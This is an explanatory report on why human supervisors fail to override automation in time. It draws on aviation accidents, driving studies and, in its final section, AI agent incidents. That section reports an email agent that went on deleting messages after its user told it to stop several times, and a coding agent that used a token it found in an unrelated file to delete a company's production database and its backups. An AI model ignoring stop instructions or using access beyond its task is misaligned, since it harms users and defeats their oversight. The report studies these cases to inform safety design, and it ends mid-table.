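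Mumaw and Billman give several reasons why someone can look at a display without taking it in. A pilot may be listening to a complicated radio message or thinking about a vacation. People also overlook things they don't expect. In a well-known experiment, almost half of the viewers following the action in a video didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Pilots also sometimes notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking directly at it. Eye-tracking is therefore an imperfect measure of what they have noticed.

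In a smaller experiment by Björklund and colleagues, summarized by Mumaw and colleagues, pilots missed changes at a similar rate. Six crews each flew a 737 simulator twice from Amsterdam to London. The mode changed 521 times, and for 40% of the 418 changes with eye-tracking data, the pilots did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds. They called out only 146 changes, and in 114 of those cases, the pilot spoke before looking at the annunciator. Those pilots may have been announcing the mode they had selected, and a callout made that way can't reveal that the aircraft is in a different one.

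A second pilot may not catch what the first misses, because pilots tend to look at the same things. *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) reports on 17 crews who flew approaches in a 737 simulator. With the autopilot on, the pilot flying looked less at the attitude indicator and more at the navigation display, and the monitoring pilot shifted attention in the same way. On Air Inter 148, both pilots were watching the horizontal path. If each pilot independently missed 35% of mode changes, both would miss only about 12%, but when they watch the same thing, the chance that both miss a change elsewhere can be close to the chance that one pilot alone would miss it.

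These figures can help designers decide when to start timing an override. If the only sign of a failure is a new mode on the display, a designer should assume that about a third of pilots will not have looked at it after 20 seconds, and that some who looked will not have understood it. The rates come from small groups in simulators, so they are not standard values for every aircraft, but they are a reason not to rely on mode text.

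### How common automation surprise is

The Dutch estimate is about three automation surprises per pilot a year. Joris Field's survey of 145 pilots found an average of two mode confusions a year, according to Avi-Go's *Automation Surprise*. The same article says the FAA's 2013 report on flight path management found that automation-related surprise was a factor in 23% of the accidents and 45% of the incidents reviewed. A Flight Safety Foundation task force examined 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing from 1984 to 1997, and found that poor interaction with automatic flight systems was a causal factor in 20% of them.

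These percentages do not tell us how dangerous a surprise is. For that, we would also need to know how many flights had a surprise and landed safely. Consider an invented airline fleet that makes 10 million flights and has 10 accidents, two of which involve a surprise:

| | Surprise on 1 flight in 100 | Surprise on 1 flight in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flights with a surprise | 100,000 | 2 million |
| Accidents on those flights | 2 | 2 |
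| Accident risk with a surprise | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Accident risk without a surprise | About 1 in 1.2 million | 1 in 1 million |

When surprise is a factor in 20% of accidents, the risk it adds depends on how common surprises are. Flights with a surprise are about 25 times as dangerous as other flights if surprises are rare, but no more dangerous if they happen on every fifth flight.

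Pilot surveys can give a rough estimate of how often surprises happen. A pilot who flies 300 times a year and reports three surprises is surprised on about 1% of flights. But surveys leave out harmless surprises that pilots didn't notice, while accident investigators may spend months reconstructing a single flight from its recorders. Combining the two sources would therefore overstate how dangerous surprises are.

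Even a correct comparison would not prove that the surprises caused the accidents, because many surprises happen on busy approaches, which are riskier for other reasons too. The counts also leave out crashes that automation prevented and how long the crew took to notice the problem. A designer who wants to predict a late override will learn more from timed simulator studies.

### What reliable automation does to attention

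A pilot who has checked the same display thousands of times and always found what they expected has little reason to keep checking it as carefully. A failure may occur somewhere in the fleet every month without most pilots ever experiencing one. Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, calls these failures "black swans", events so rare that users don't expect to experience them.

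Watching for something rare is also tiring. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which people's performance on a monitoring task declined after as little as 15 minutes. Casner and Schooler had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator. According to a Flight Safety Foundation article, the researchers asked the pilots at intervals whether they were thinking about the immediate task, planning ahead or thinking about something unrelated. The pilots' minds did wander, though they seemed able to hold off unrelated thoughts when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. That helps during a planned descent, but not when a failure happens without warning.

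Drivers can also rely too heavily on an automated system, which *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) calls automation bias. This bias can lead people to do nothing because the system has not warned them, or to follow the system when it is wrong. In 2016, Tesla's president tested the company's Autopilot driver assistance and wrote that he had missed exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. Weeks later, a driver using Autopilot died when his car hit a white trailer that the system had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. Investigators found that he had been watching a movie and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel.

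The car did warn the driver, so attention alone can't explain his failure to respond. But a system that works well for long periods also gives people more opportunity to do other things. US regulators later concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million vehicles in December 2023 and added more alerts through a software update, but regulators opened another investigation a few months later.

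Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for this trade-off in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, comparing different degrees of automation. The degree depends on what the system does and how much it leaves to the person. It is low for a system that highlights information and high for one that chooses an action and carries it out.

In a study Wickens worked on, people performed better and had less work as the degree of automation increased, as long as the system functioned properly. But they were also less aware of the situation, and they performed worse when the automation failed. These problems were most likely to appear when the system went from analyzing information to choosing actions.

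Automation can still make a task safer when supervisors miss many of its failures. Suppose people who do a task by hand make a serious mistake once in 1,000 attempts, while an automated system fails once in 10,000. If its supervisor misses half of those failures, serious mistakes drop to one in 20,000. A company could reasonably choose the automated system, but it would be wrong to assume that the supervisor will catch most of its failures.

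Wickens suggests making automation easier to understand while people use it, for instance by displaying the data behind a recommendation or how reliable the recommendation is. Of 15 studies that Wickens and colleagues reviewed, 12 found that this transparency reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that it increased the harm. The information has to be simple, though, because a supervisor studying an elaborate explanation may stop watching the aircraft.

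### The dispute over complacency

People often describe a supervisor who fails to check reliable automation as complacent. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel object that this only renames the failure. An investigator finds that a pilot didn't check a display, concludes that the pilot was complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the missed check. If the missed check is the only evidence of complacency, nothing could show that the explanation is wrong. Replacing "complacency" with "overconfidence" or "loss of situation awareness" doesn't help unless someone can measure those separately from the missed check.

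Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Trust in Automation* (2008) that researchers can measure such things separately, and have done so in many experiments. To study complacency, for example, they can compare how often people look at an automated instrument with how often they would need to look to catch a failure. They can then test the prediction that people check less when the automation becomes more reliable or when they have other work to do. An experiment could contradict this prediction, so the explanation isn't circular.

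The reply is convincing for experiments that measure where people look, but it is less useful to an accident investigator who has only a voice recording and the aircraft's flight data. Calling the Air Inter crew complacent would explain less than the Commission's finding that both pilots were busy with the horizontal path. It would also suggest the wrong remedy, since telling the pilots to be more careful would not have made the number on the panel less ambiguous.

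In the 747-400 experiment, nine pilots looked at VNAV ALT and left it active. Checking more often would not have been enough for them, because they needed to know what the mode would do or to have a display that made it obvious. In *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) similarly argue that poor mode awareness is not simply a pilot problem.

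## Why supervisors who notice a failure may still respond late or wrongly

A supervisor can notice a failure within seconds and still take minutes to find the right override. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The pilots felt the nose drop and pulled back on the control column, but this did not stop the software that was lowering the nose.

### How one faulty sensor kept lowering the nose

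The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing's tests showed that they would tend to push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabilizer to bring the nose down. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), Boeing needed MCAS to make the MAX handle enough like its predecessor for pilots to switch to it without simulator training.

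MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted, and it relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor failed and showed a steep angle, MCAS lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Over 17 years, Boeing had recorded 25 stall warnings on 737s, about one for every 10 million flight hours, and most came from faulty sensors.

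The false reading also set off other warnings. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) covers three flights with the same fault. On each, the captain's control column shook, which normally means the aircraft is about to stall. Messages also appeared because the captain's airspeed and altitude readings no longer matched the first officer's. A message about the angle-of-attack sensors would have been more useful. Boeing had intended to include one, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that Lion Air had not chosen.

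Pilots had several ways to oppose MCAS, but some worked better than others. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupts automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing designed MCAS to disable this feature while it was operating. Pilots could still stop or reverse the stabilizer with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but this also reset MCAS, which lowered the nose again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a steep angle. To stop MCAS for good, pilots had to move two cutout switches between the seats, which disconnected the trim motor, and then trim by turning a wheel by hand.

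A partial correction could therefore be worse than none. Suppose the stabilizer starts in the neutral position and can tilt 4.2 degrees nose-down. MCAS moves it 2.5 degrees each time, and the pilot trims back only 1.5 degrees:

| | After MCAS activates | After the pilot's correction |
|---|---|---|
| First time | 2.5 degrees nose-down | 1.0 degree |
| Second time | 3.5 degrees | 2.0 degrees |
| Third time | 4.2 degrees, the limit | 2.7 degrees, if the pilot still has control |

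A pilot who never touched the trim switches would have stayed at 2.5 degrees, because nothing would have reset MCAS. Trimming all the way back each time would have let a pilot keep countering MCAS indefinitely. The numbers for the pilot's corrections are invented, but KNKT describes the same gradual loss of control.

### How three crews responded to the same fault

The first crew, flying Lion Air flight 43 from Denpasar to Jakarta on October 28, 2018, landed safely. The captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft left the ground. He knew engineers had just replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor. He compared the instruments, found his own were wrong and had the first officer fly. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, warned them that the aircraft was diving. The first officer complained that the column was too heavy to hold.

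The captain noticed that the stabilizer kept moving a few seconds after the first officer stopped trimming. He decided to treat this as a runaway stabilizer, a failure that 737 pilots learn to handle from memory, and used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. It took him 3 minutes and 40 seconds to do this, and MCAS activated 12 times in that period. When he later switched the electric trim back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he turned it off again. The crew flew on to Jakarta with the column still shaking.

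In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude messages and a warning light, but not the shaking column, the runaway stabilizer or the cutout switches. The engineers in Jakarta therefore worked on the wrong problem, and the next crew did not hear about the solution.

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 took off in the same aircraft the next morning. About a minute after takeoff, the captain asked the first officer to perform the memorized steps for unreliable airspeed. The first officer did not, and took more than three and a half minutes to find the checklist and start reading it. Meanwhile, the crew had extended the flaps again for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. They could not have known this, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. They retracted the flaps without any recorded discussion, and MCAS started again.

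For the next five minutes, the captain countered each activation with enough trim to keep the aircraft under control. He then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much he had been trimming. In the 48 seconds after MCAS next activated, it trimmed nose-down for a total of 23 seconds and the first officer trimmed nose-up for only 10. The first officer was soon pulling back with more than 90 pounds of force, but the aircraft was descending at over 10,000 feet per minute. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

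Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, with 157 people on board. By then the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described repeated nose-down trim and told pilots to set the stabilizer trim switches to cutout and leave them there. This crew found the right switches much faster than the first Lion Air crew. The *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) by EAIB, Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, uses flight recorder data to show that a third nose-down command came 21 seconds after the second began and that the stabilizer did not move. This fits with the crew having used the cutout switches.

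But the switches did not return the stabilizer to its earlier position, so it stayed tilted nose-down. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* notes that the engines also stayed at takeoff thrust. The aircraft therefore gained speed and became harder to control. The crew found that they could not trim by hand, and they held the nose up by force for about two and a half minutes. The recorder then shows two brief electric trim inputs, so they had apparently switched the motor back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft hit the ground about half a minute after the trim inputs.

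| | Lion Air 43 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the left sensor | About 20 degrees | About 20 degrees | Up to 59 degrees |
| Pilots in the cockpit | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Guidance on this failure | None | None | FAA directive |
| Use of the cutout switches | After 3 minutes and 40 seconds | Never | After the second activation, but apparently reversed later |
| Outcome | Landed safely | Crashed | Crashed |

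The surviving crew had several advantages, including a third pilot and a captain who knew about the replaced sensor and could think while someone else flew. We can't tell from three flights which of these saved them. But the Ethiopian flight shows, as Nagoya did, that the right override can fail if the system is already in a bad state.

Investigators disagreed about how much the Ethiopian pilots' actions mattered. AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023) describes harsh criticism from the American and French authorities after Ethiopia blamed only Boeing. The pilots' mistakes are still evidence for designers, because if two of three trained crews could not manage a failure, a safety assessment should not have relied on crews to manage it.

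### What Boeing assumed and what it tested

Boeing told the NTSB that it had assessed MCAS using the same four assumptions about pilots that it used for flight controls on all its models. These assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance.

| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognize an unwanted control movement and can counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure | Pilots pulled back within seconds, but this was not enough once the stabilizer had moved too far |
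| Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength | Pilots pulled with as much as 103 pounds on Lion Air 610 and 110 on Ethiopian 302, while the certification limit for a short two-handed pull is 75 |
| Pilots immediately trim away heavy control forces | The captain of Lion Air 610 mostly did, but his first officer and the Ethiopian captain did so only in part |
| Trained pilots follow the memorized procedure | One crew did so after 3 minutes and 40 seconds, one never did, and one apparently reversed it |

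Boeing also followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds. That was about right for the first movement of the column. The captain of Lion Air 610 pulled back less than two seconds after MCAS first activated, and the previous crew reacted in two to three seconds. However, the captain did not use electric trim until MCAS had been moving the stabilizer for 10 seconds, and the previous crew, the only one to land safely, took 220 seconds to find the cutout switches. Both flights would have passed a test that measured only the time to the pilot's first reaction.

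When Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, its engineers moved the stabilizer as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the heavier column, saw the nose drop and could see the trim wheel turning. But the engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor that would cause the movement, so the column did not shake and no airspeed or altitude messages appeared. The pilots had one obvious problem to solve and did not have to decide, as a real crew did, which of several warnings to deal with first.

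Because of this omission, the tests could not check the first and fourth assumptions under realistic conditions. On Lion Air 610, the noise of the shaking column may have drowned out the trim wheel, and the airspeed messages led the crew to the wrong checklist. The stabilizer also did not move as it would in the runaway that pilots had learned about, which is typically continuous. MCAS stopped after several seconds, paused when the pilots trimmed and then started again.

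The tests also left out the most dangerous behavior. Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabilizer movement. After flight tests, it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed. KNKT found that Boeing had tested an unwanted activation only up to the 0.6-degree limit at high speed. Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations but considered them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would fully correct the trim after each one.

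Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as a "major" failure, two levels below "catastrophic". With that rating, Boeing could skip the more detailed analyses that trace how individual faults lead to an accident, and could let MCAS depend on a single sensor. Because Boeing assumed pilots would respond correctly, the aircraft had less protection for cases when they didn't.

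### What the NTSB recommended and what the FAA changed

In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted Boeing to reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account all the alerts a failure could produce, and to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also wanted other manufacturers to do the same for their airliners, and the FAA to notify foreign regulators.

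The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop tested methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and then to require them in certification. A joint FAA-industry study had already found in 2002 that existing ways to assess human error were not very satisfactory. In its last two recommendations, the NTSB called for standards for cockpit systems that help pilots diagnose a failure and show them what to do first, and for a requirement to install such systems.

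Boeing changed MCAS so that a late or partial response from pilots would do less harm. According to Boeing, the new software activates only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer so far that pilots can't counter it with the control column. Pilots no longer have to find the cutout switches before repeated activations move the stabilizer beyond that point.

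When the FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, it required the new software, a working alert for disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors, revised checklists and simulator training for pilots. A month later, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

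In 2024, the FAA revised its general rules for safety assessments. The revision deals mainly with hidden equipment failures that become dangerous when something else breaks. It makes a single undetected fault less likely to put a crew in danger, but it does not provide the tested method the NTSB had asked for to predict how pilots will respond.

### Why the crew of Air France 447 did not recognize a stall

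Pilots can also fail to understand a problem when the automation has switched itself off. On June 1, 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when its airspeed readings became unreliable. Ice crystals had probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, according to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). The autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls changed to a backup mode without the usual stall protection. The captain was resting, and two copilots were at the controls.

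The fault was minor and lasted about a minute. If the pilots had kept the nose and thrust roughly where they were, the aircraft would have stayed level. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. The times below are from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French accident investigation bureau.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
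|---|---|
| 46 seconds | A continuous stall warning begins, and the aircraft stalls soon afterwards |
| About 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returns to the cockpit |
| 1 minute 40 seconds | The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is still stalled |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hits the ocean, killing all 228 people on board |

On Air France Flight 447, the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds without a break, and the pilots never mentioned it, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. To recover from a stall, a pilot has to lower the nose. The crew had 3 minutes and 37 seconds between the start of the continuous warning and impact. They couldn't have used all of that time, because a recovery takes thousands of feet, but they had far longer than the 11 seconds between the alert and impact on Asiana 214.

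Other signals conflicted with the stall warning or may have masked it. At times, the flight director displayed a command to raise the nose, the opposite of what the aircraft needed. An altitude alarm was also sounding. In The Independent's *Final verdict on Air France 447*, Roger Rapoport, who wrote a book about the accident, suggests that this alarm might have kept the pilots from hearing the stall warning, though nobody can ask them what they heard. The cockpit had no angle-of-attack display, which would have shown the stall directly.

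The stall warning became misleading. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. To someone who did not understand this, lowering the nose would have seemed to cause the stall, and raising the nose would have seemed to end it.

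According to Flying, the BEA concluded that the pilots were completely surprised and then suffered "the total loss of cognitive control of the situation". This describes the crew's condition but does not fully explain it. Knowing about the conflicting signals is more useful to a designer, who can remove them before a flight. These signals raise q in the earlier formula, the probability that the supervisor never notices or misdiagnoses the problem. The Air France crew, like the operators at Three Mile Island, were hindered more by not understanding the problem than by a lack of time.

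### What experiments on surprise found

Airline pilots regularly practice stalls and engine failures in simulators, and nearly all of them do well. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested whether this practice helps when a pilot does not expect the failure. They gave 18 airline pilots three routine training problems: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure during takeoff. Each pilot faced each problem both in the familiar way and in less predictable circumstances.

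The pilots responded correctly and in similar ways when the problems came as they do in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same problems came unexpectedly. The researchers thought routine training gives pilots plenty of practice in carrying out a response but little in recognizing when they need it.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect for stalls alone in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. Twenty airline pilots recovered from a stall in a moving simulator, once when they expected it and once when they did not. They had more trouble following the recommended steps when the stall surprised them. Because the same pilots did both recoveries, differences in basic ability can't explain the result.

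Both experiments were small, and a pilot in a simulator knows that nobody will die. A real emergency would probably be more frightening, so the experiments may understate the effect. They also suggest that if a test crew knows which failure is coming, the measured median response time and spread will both be too small. In the earlier example of a pump that needs an operator within 120 seconds, raising the median from 40 to 60 seconds and σ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the probability of a late response from 3% to about 22%.

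Less predictable training may help. In a later experiment by Landman and colleagues (2018), one group of pilots practiced control problems in an unpredictable order and in varied situations, while another practiced them predictably. The first group did better when a new problem took them by surprise. But each group had only ten pilots, and the test came soon after the training, so the experiment doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

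### Which skills pilots lose

Bainbridge expected operators to become clumsy at controlling a process by hand if they rarely did it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested this idea in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator through routine and unusual situations, with different amounts of automation. The researchers graded their flying and asked what they were thinking about while they flew.

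The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who said they seldom practiced. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental work that automation normally does, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognizing that an instrument had failed.

This suggests that old manual skills come back fairly easily, which is partly good news for anyone who relies on overrides. But an override depends on recognizing the failure first, and that was among the skills that had faded. The captain of Lion Air 610 similarly trimmed the aircraft well enough to keep it flying for five minutes but did not work out what was moving the stabilizer. He had never heard of MCAS, however, so his case reflects missing knowledge at least as much as lost skill.

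The 2014 experiment did not follow the same pilots over several years, so it can't show how quickly skills fade. Its participants had learned to fly before relying on automation, but people who have always worked with an automated system may have no earlier skill to recover. The pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to keep more of their thinking skills, so practising manual control may not be enough on its own.

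### Taking back control of a car

Researchers have measured human takeovers from automation far more often in cars than in cockpits. In a typical experiment, a participant sits in a driving simulator while the car steers itself. The participant may be reading or watching a video when an alarm signals them to take over, for instance because a broken-down vehicle is blocking the lane. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the alarm to the participant's first braking or steering.

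Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but the averages in individual experiments ranged from less than one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or tablet, or doing another task that took their eyes off the road. They responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a visual signal alone. They were also faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment, which fits with the experiments on surprised pilots.

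Drivers also responded faster when the situation was more urgent. Someone with 20 seconds before reaching an obstacle may finish a sentence before looking up, so a long takeover time doesn't prove that the driver couldn't have responded sooner. It's therefore risky to apply an average from one experiment to situations where drivers have more or less time.

The meta-analysis also found that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer. The lognormal formula predicts this if σ stays about the same. In that case, if distraction doubles the median time, it also doubles the 95th percentile. With a σ of 0.6, a median of 3 seconds gives a 95th percentile of about 8 seconds, and a median of 6 seconds gives about 16.

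A driver who brakes or steers at once may not yet know what is in the next lane. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how long drivers take to understand the traffic around them. They showed 34 people animated clips of traffic on a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, the participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds.

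Participants placed the cars more accurately as the clips lengthened to about 7 to 12 seconds, and their judgments of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. At 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour), a car travels 81 meters in the average takeover time of 2.7 seconds, but 210 to 360 meters in the 7 to 12 seconds participants needed to get a good idea of where the other cars were.

The participants watched a screen rather than driving, and they had to remember every car. A real driver may need to know only whether one lane is clear, which takes less time. Braking in the same lane may require even less understanding, although it can be dangerous if another car is close behind. How much a supervisor has to understand therefore depends on which override is safe. When the supervisor has to choose between several overrides, a designer who measures only the time until the supervisor first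 touches the controls will underestimate how long the supervisor needs.

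## Overriding AI agents that act on computers

A pilot's disconnect button acts directly on the autopilot, but someone supervising an AI agent may have only a chat window. A typed "stop" can reach the agent late or have no effect, as an incident in February 2026 showed. The agent can also finish a harmful step before anyone reads what it is about to do, as another incident showed that April.

### What a stop can still prevent

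Before each command, the software that runs an agent collects the user's request, any standing instructions and the results of earlier steps into one long text. The language model reads this text to plan the next step.

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, identify four points where a person can step in: before handing over the task, once the agent has a plan, while it carries the plan out, and when it delivers the result. The first two are chances to consent to the work, the third is mainly a chance to interrupt it, and the last is a chance to reverse it.

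What an interruption achieves depends on what the agent is doing when the stop arrives:

| What is happening when the stop arrives | What the stop does |
|---|---|
| The model is still producing a plan or command | The software discards the text, and nothing has changed |
| A command is waiting for approval | The command never runs |
| A command is running on the user's computer | The software may be able to end it, but files it has already deleted stay deleted |
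| A request has reached another company's server | The server normally completes the request, even though the agent has stopped |
| Other agents are working on parts of the task | They may carry on unless the stop reaches them too |

A typed message is usually slower than a stop button. The model can't read it until the software adds it to the model's input, which may happen after the current command or only after the whole task. If a command takes 40 seconds and the user types "stop" five seconds after it starts, the model can't respond for another 35 seconds. In the calculation for cockpit alerts, this wait would be part of t3, the time the equipment takes to respond. Even after reading the message, the model may produce another command.

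### How an agent kept deleting emails after its user said stop

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can take instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected it to her email (Krebs on Security, 2026). She told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. According to TechBriefly (2026), this worked for weeks on a small test inbox. But on her main inbox, the agent began deleting emails without asking.

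The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Yue's account and describes her screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended it there.

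The agent should have waited for Yue's approval, and she blamed compaction for its failure to do so. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of a long task exceeds that limit, the software replaces older parts with a summary. Yue said her main inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait was lost as a result. Her test inbox was too small to reveal the problem, however long she tested it. CoClaw, an anonymous website, notes that nobody has independently confirmed this explanation and that Yue's exact setup isn't public. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to Yue.

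Losing the instruction would have mattered much less if the stop messages had worked. The public accounts don't show whether those messages waited in a queue or whether the model processed them and continued. A faster channel would fix the first problem, but the second requires a control that doesn't depend on the model. Yue had such a control, but it was at another computer. The Nagoya crew had a working control closer to hand, on the control wheel, but they also didn't use it in time.

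The delay did more harm because the agent worked quickly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time Yue stopped it. The exact start and end times aren't public, but if the deletion lasted from 6:00 to 6:05, the agent removed about 40 emails a minute. A person deleting five emails a minute by hand would have removed only 25 in that time. Stopping the agent at 6:01 would have saved about 160 of the 200 emails. A late override can therefore still be worth making, because the harm grows with each deleted email, whereas the harm in a crash happens all at once.

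Wang and colleagues call the deletion irreversible, but the command visible in the screenshot refers to moving emails to the trash, where a user can normally recover them for a while. Yue may still have been able to undo the deletion, even if it was too late to interrupt the agent.

### How a company lost its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account of what happened on Friday, April 24, 2026. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

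The agent needed an access token, a kind of password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. With a single request, the agent deleted the storage volume that held both the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

Even an attentive supervisor would have had little chance of stopping the agent in time. On Asiana 214, an experienced instructor took about four seconds to push the thrust levers after an alarm. The agent's supervisor would have had to read a command containing a volume's identification code, realize that the code belonged to the live system, and press stop. The supervisor would probably have had much less than nine seconds to do this, because stopping the agent could help only until the request left the computer.

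| Time after the deletion | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 10 minutes | The founder alerts Railway's chief executive |
| The next morning | Customers arrive to collect cars, but the rental companies have no record of recent bookings |
| More than 30 hours | Railway still can't say whether it can recover the data |
| About three days | Railway has recovered the data |

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full.

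Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that someone who deleted a volume through the company's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a request sent directly by software, as this one was, took effect immediately. Railway has since given software requests the same 48 hours. It had also kept separate copies elsewhere for disasters. Crane complains that every token of this kind could do anything in the account. Railway replies that it offered narrower tokens but hadn't made it obvious which one to choose.

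Unlike nine seconds, 48 hours gives people time to reverse a deletion without watching the agent, but someone still has to notice it in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive at 5 p.m. on a Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, 64 hours have passed and the data is gone.

A similar deletion had happened two months earlier. Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wiped an online course platform's live system and its automatic backups. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify which system was real. Amazon's support staff helped restore the data in about 24 hours. In both cases, recovery depended on the hosting company because the deletion had also removed the user's usual backups.

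Wang and colleagues count the two kinds of failure separately in their study of 695 reported incidents. In 60 of them, the failure was visible but people had no real opportunity to stop it, as at PocketOS. In 42, someone tried to stop the system or hand control to a person and failed, as Yue did. The agent was working largely on its own in 54 of the 60 cases, but in only 17 of the 42. Many of the other 25 involved chatbots that carried on after users objected. The researchers drew on public databases of incidents, so the numbers don't measure how often agents fail in normal use.

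### What corresponds to a mode in an agent

An agent also has modes. Depending on its settings, it may run the same command immediately, wait for approval or be unable to run it. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code originally asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file, but users could turn off all these prompts. In a newer "auto" mode, a separate program checks each command and blocks those that look destructive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on several plans would start in this mode from August 14.

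Claude Code can also change how it handles approvals without being told to by the user. If the checking program blocks three commands in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This change is easy to notice because a prompt appears and the agent waits.

Saved permissions are easier to miss. Suppose a user once told Claude Code to run any Python command without asking. Because a Python program can do almost anything on a computer, auto mode ignores this rule and checks the command. If the user then switches to manual approval for a risky job, hoping for more control, the old rule applies again and Python commands run unchecked. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had saved rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything.

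| What affects the agent's response | How it can change | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
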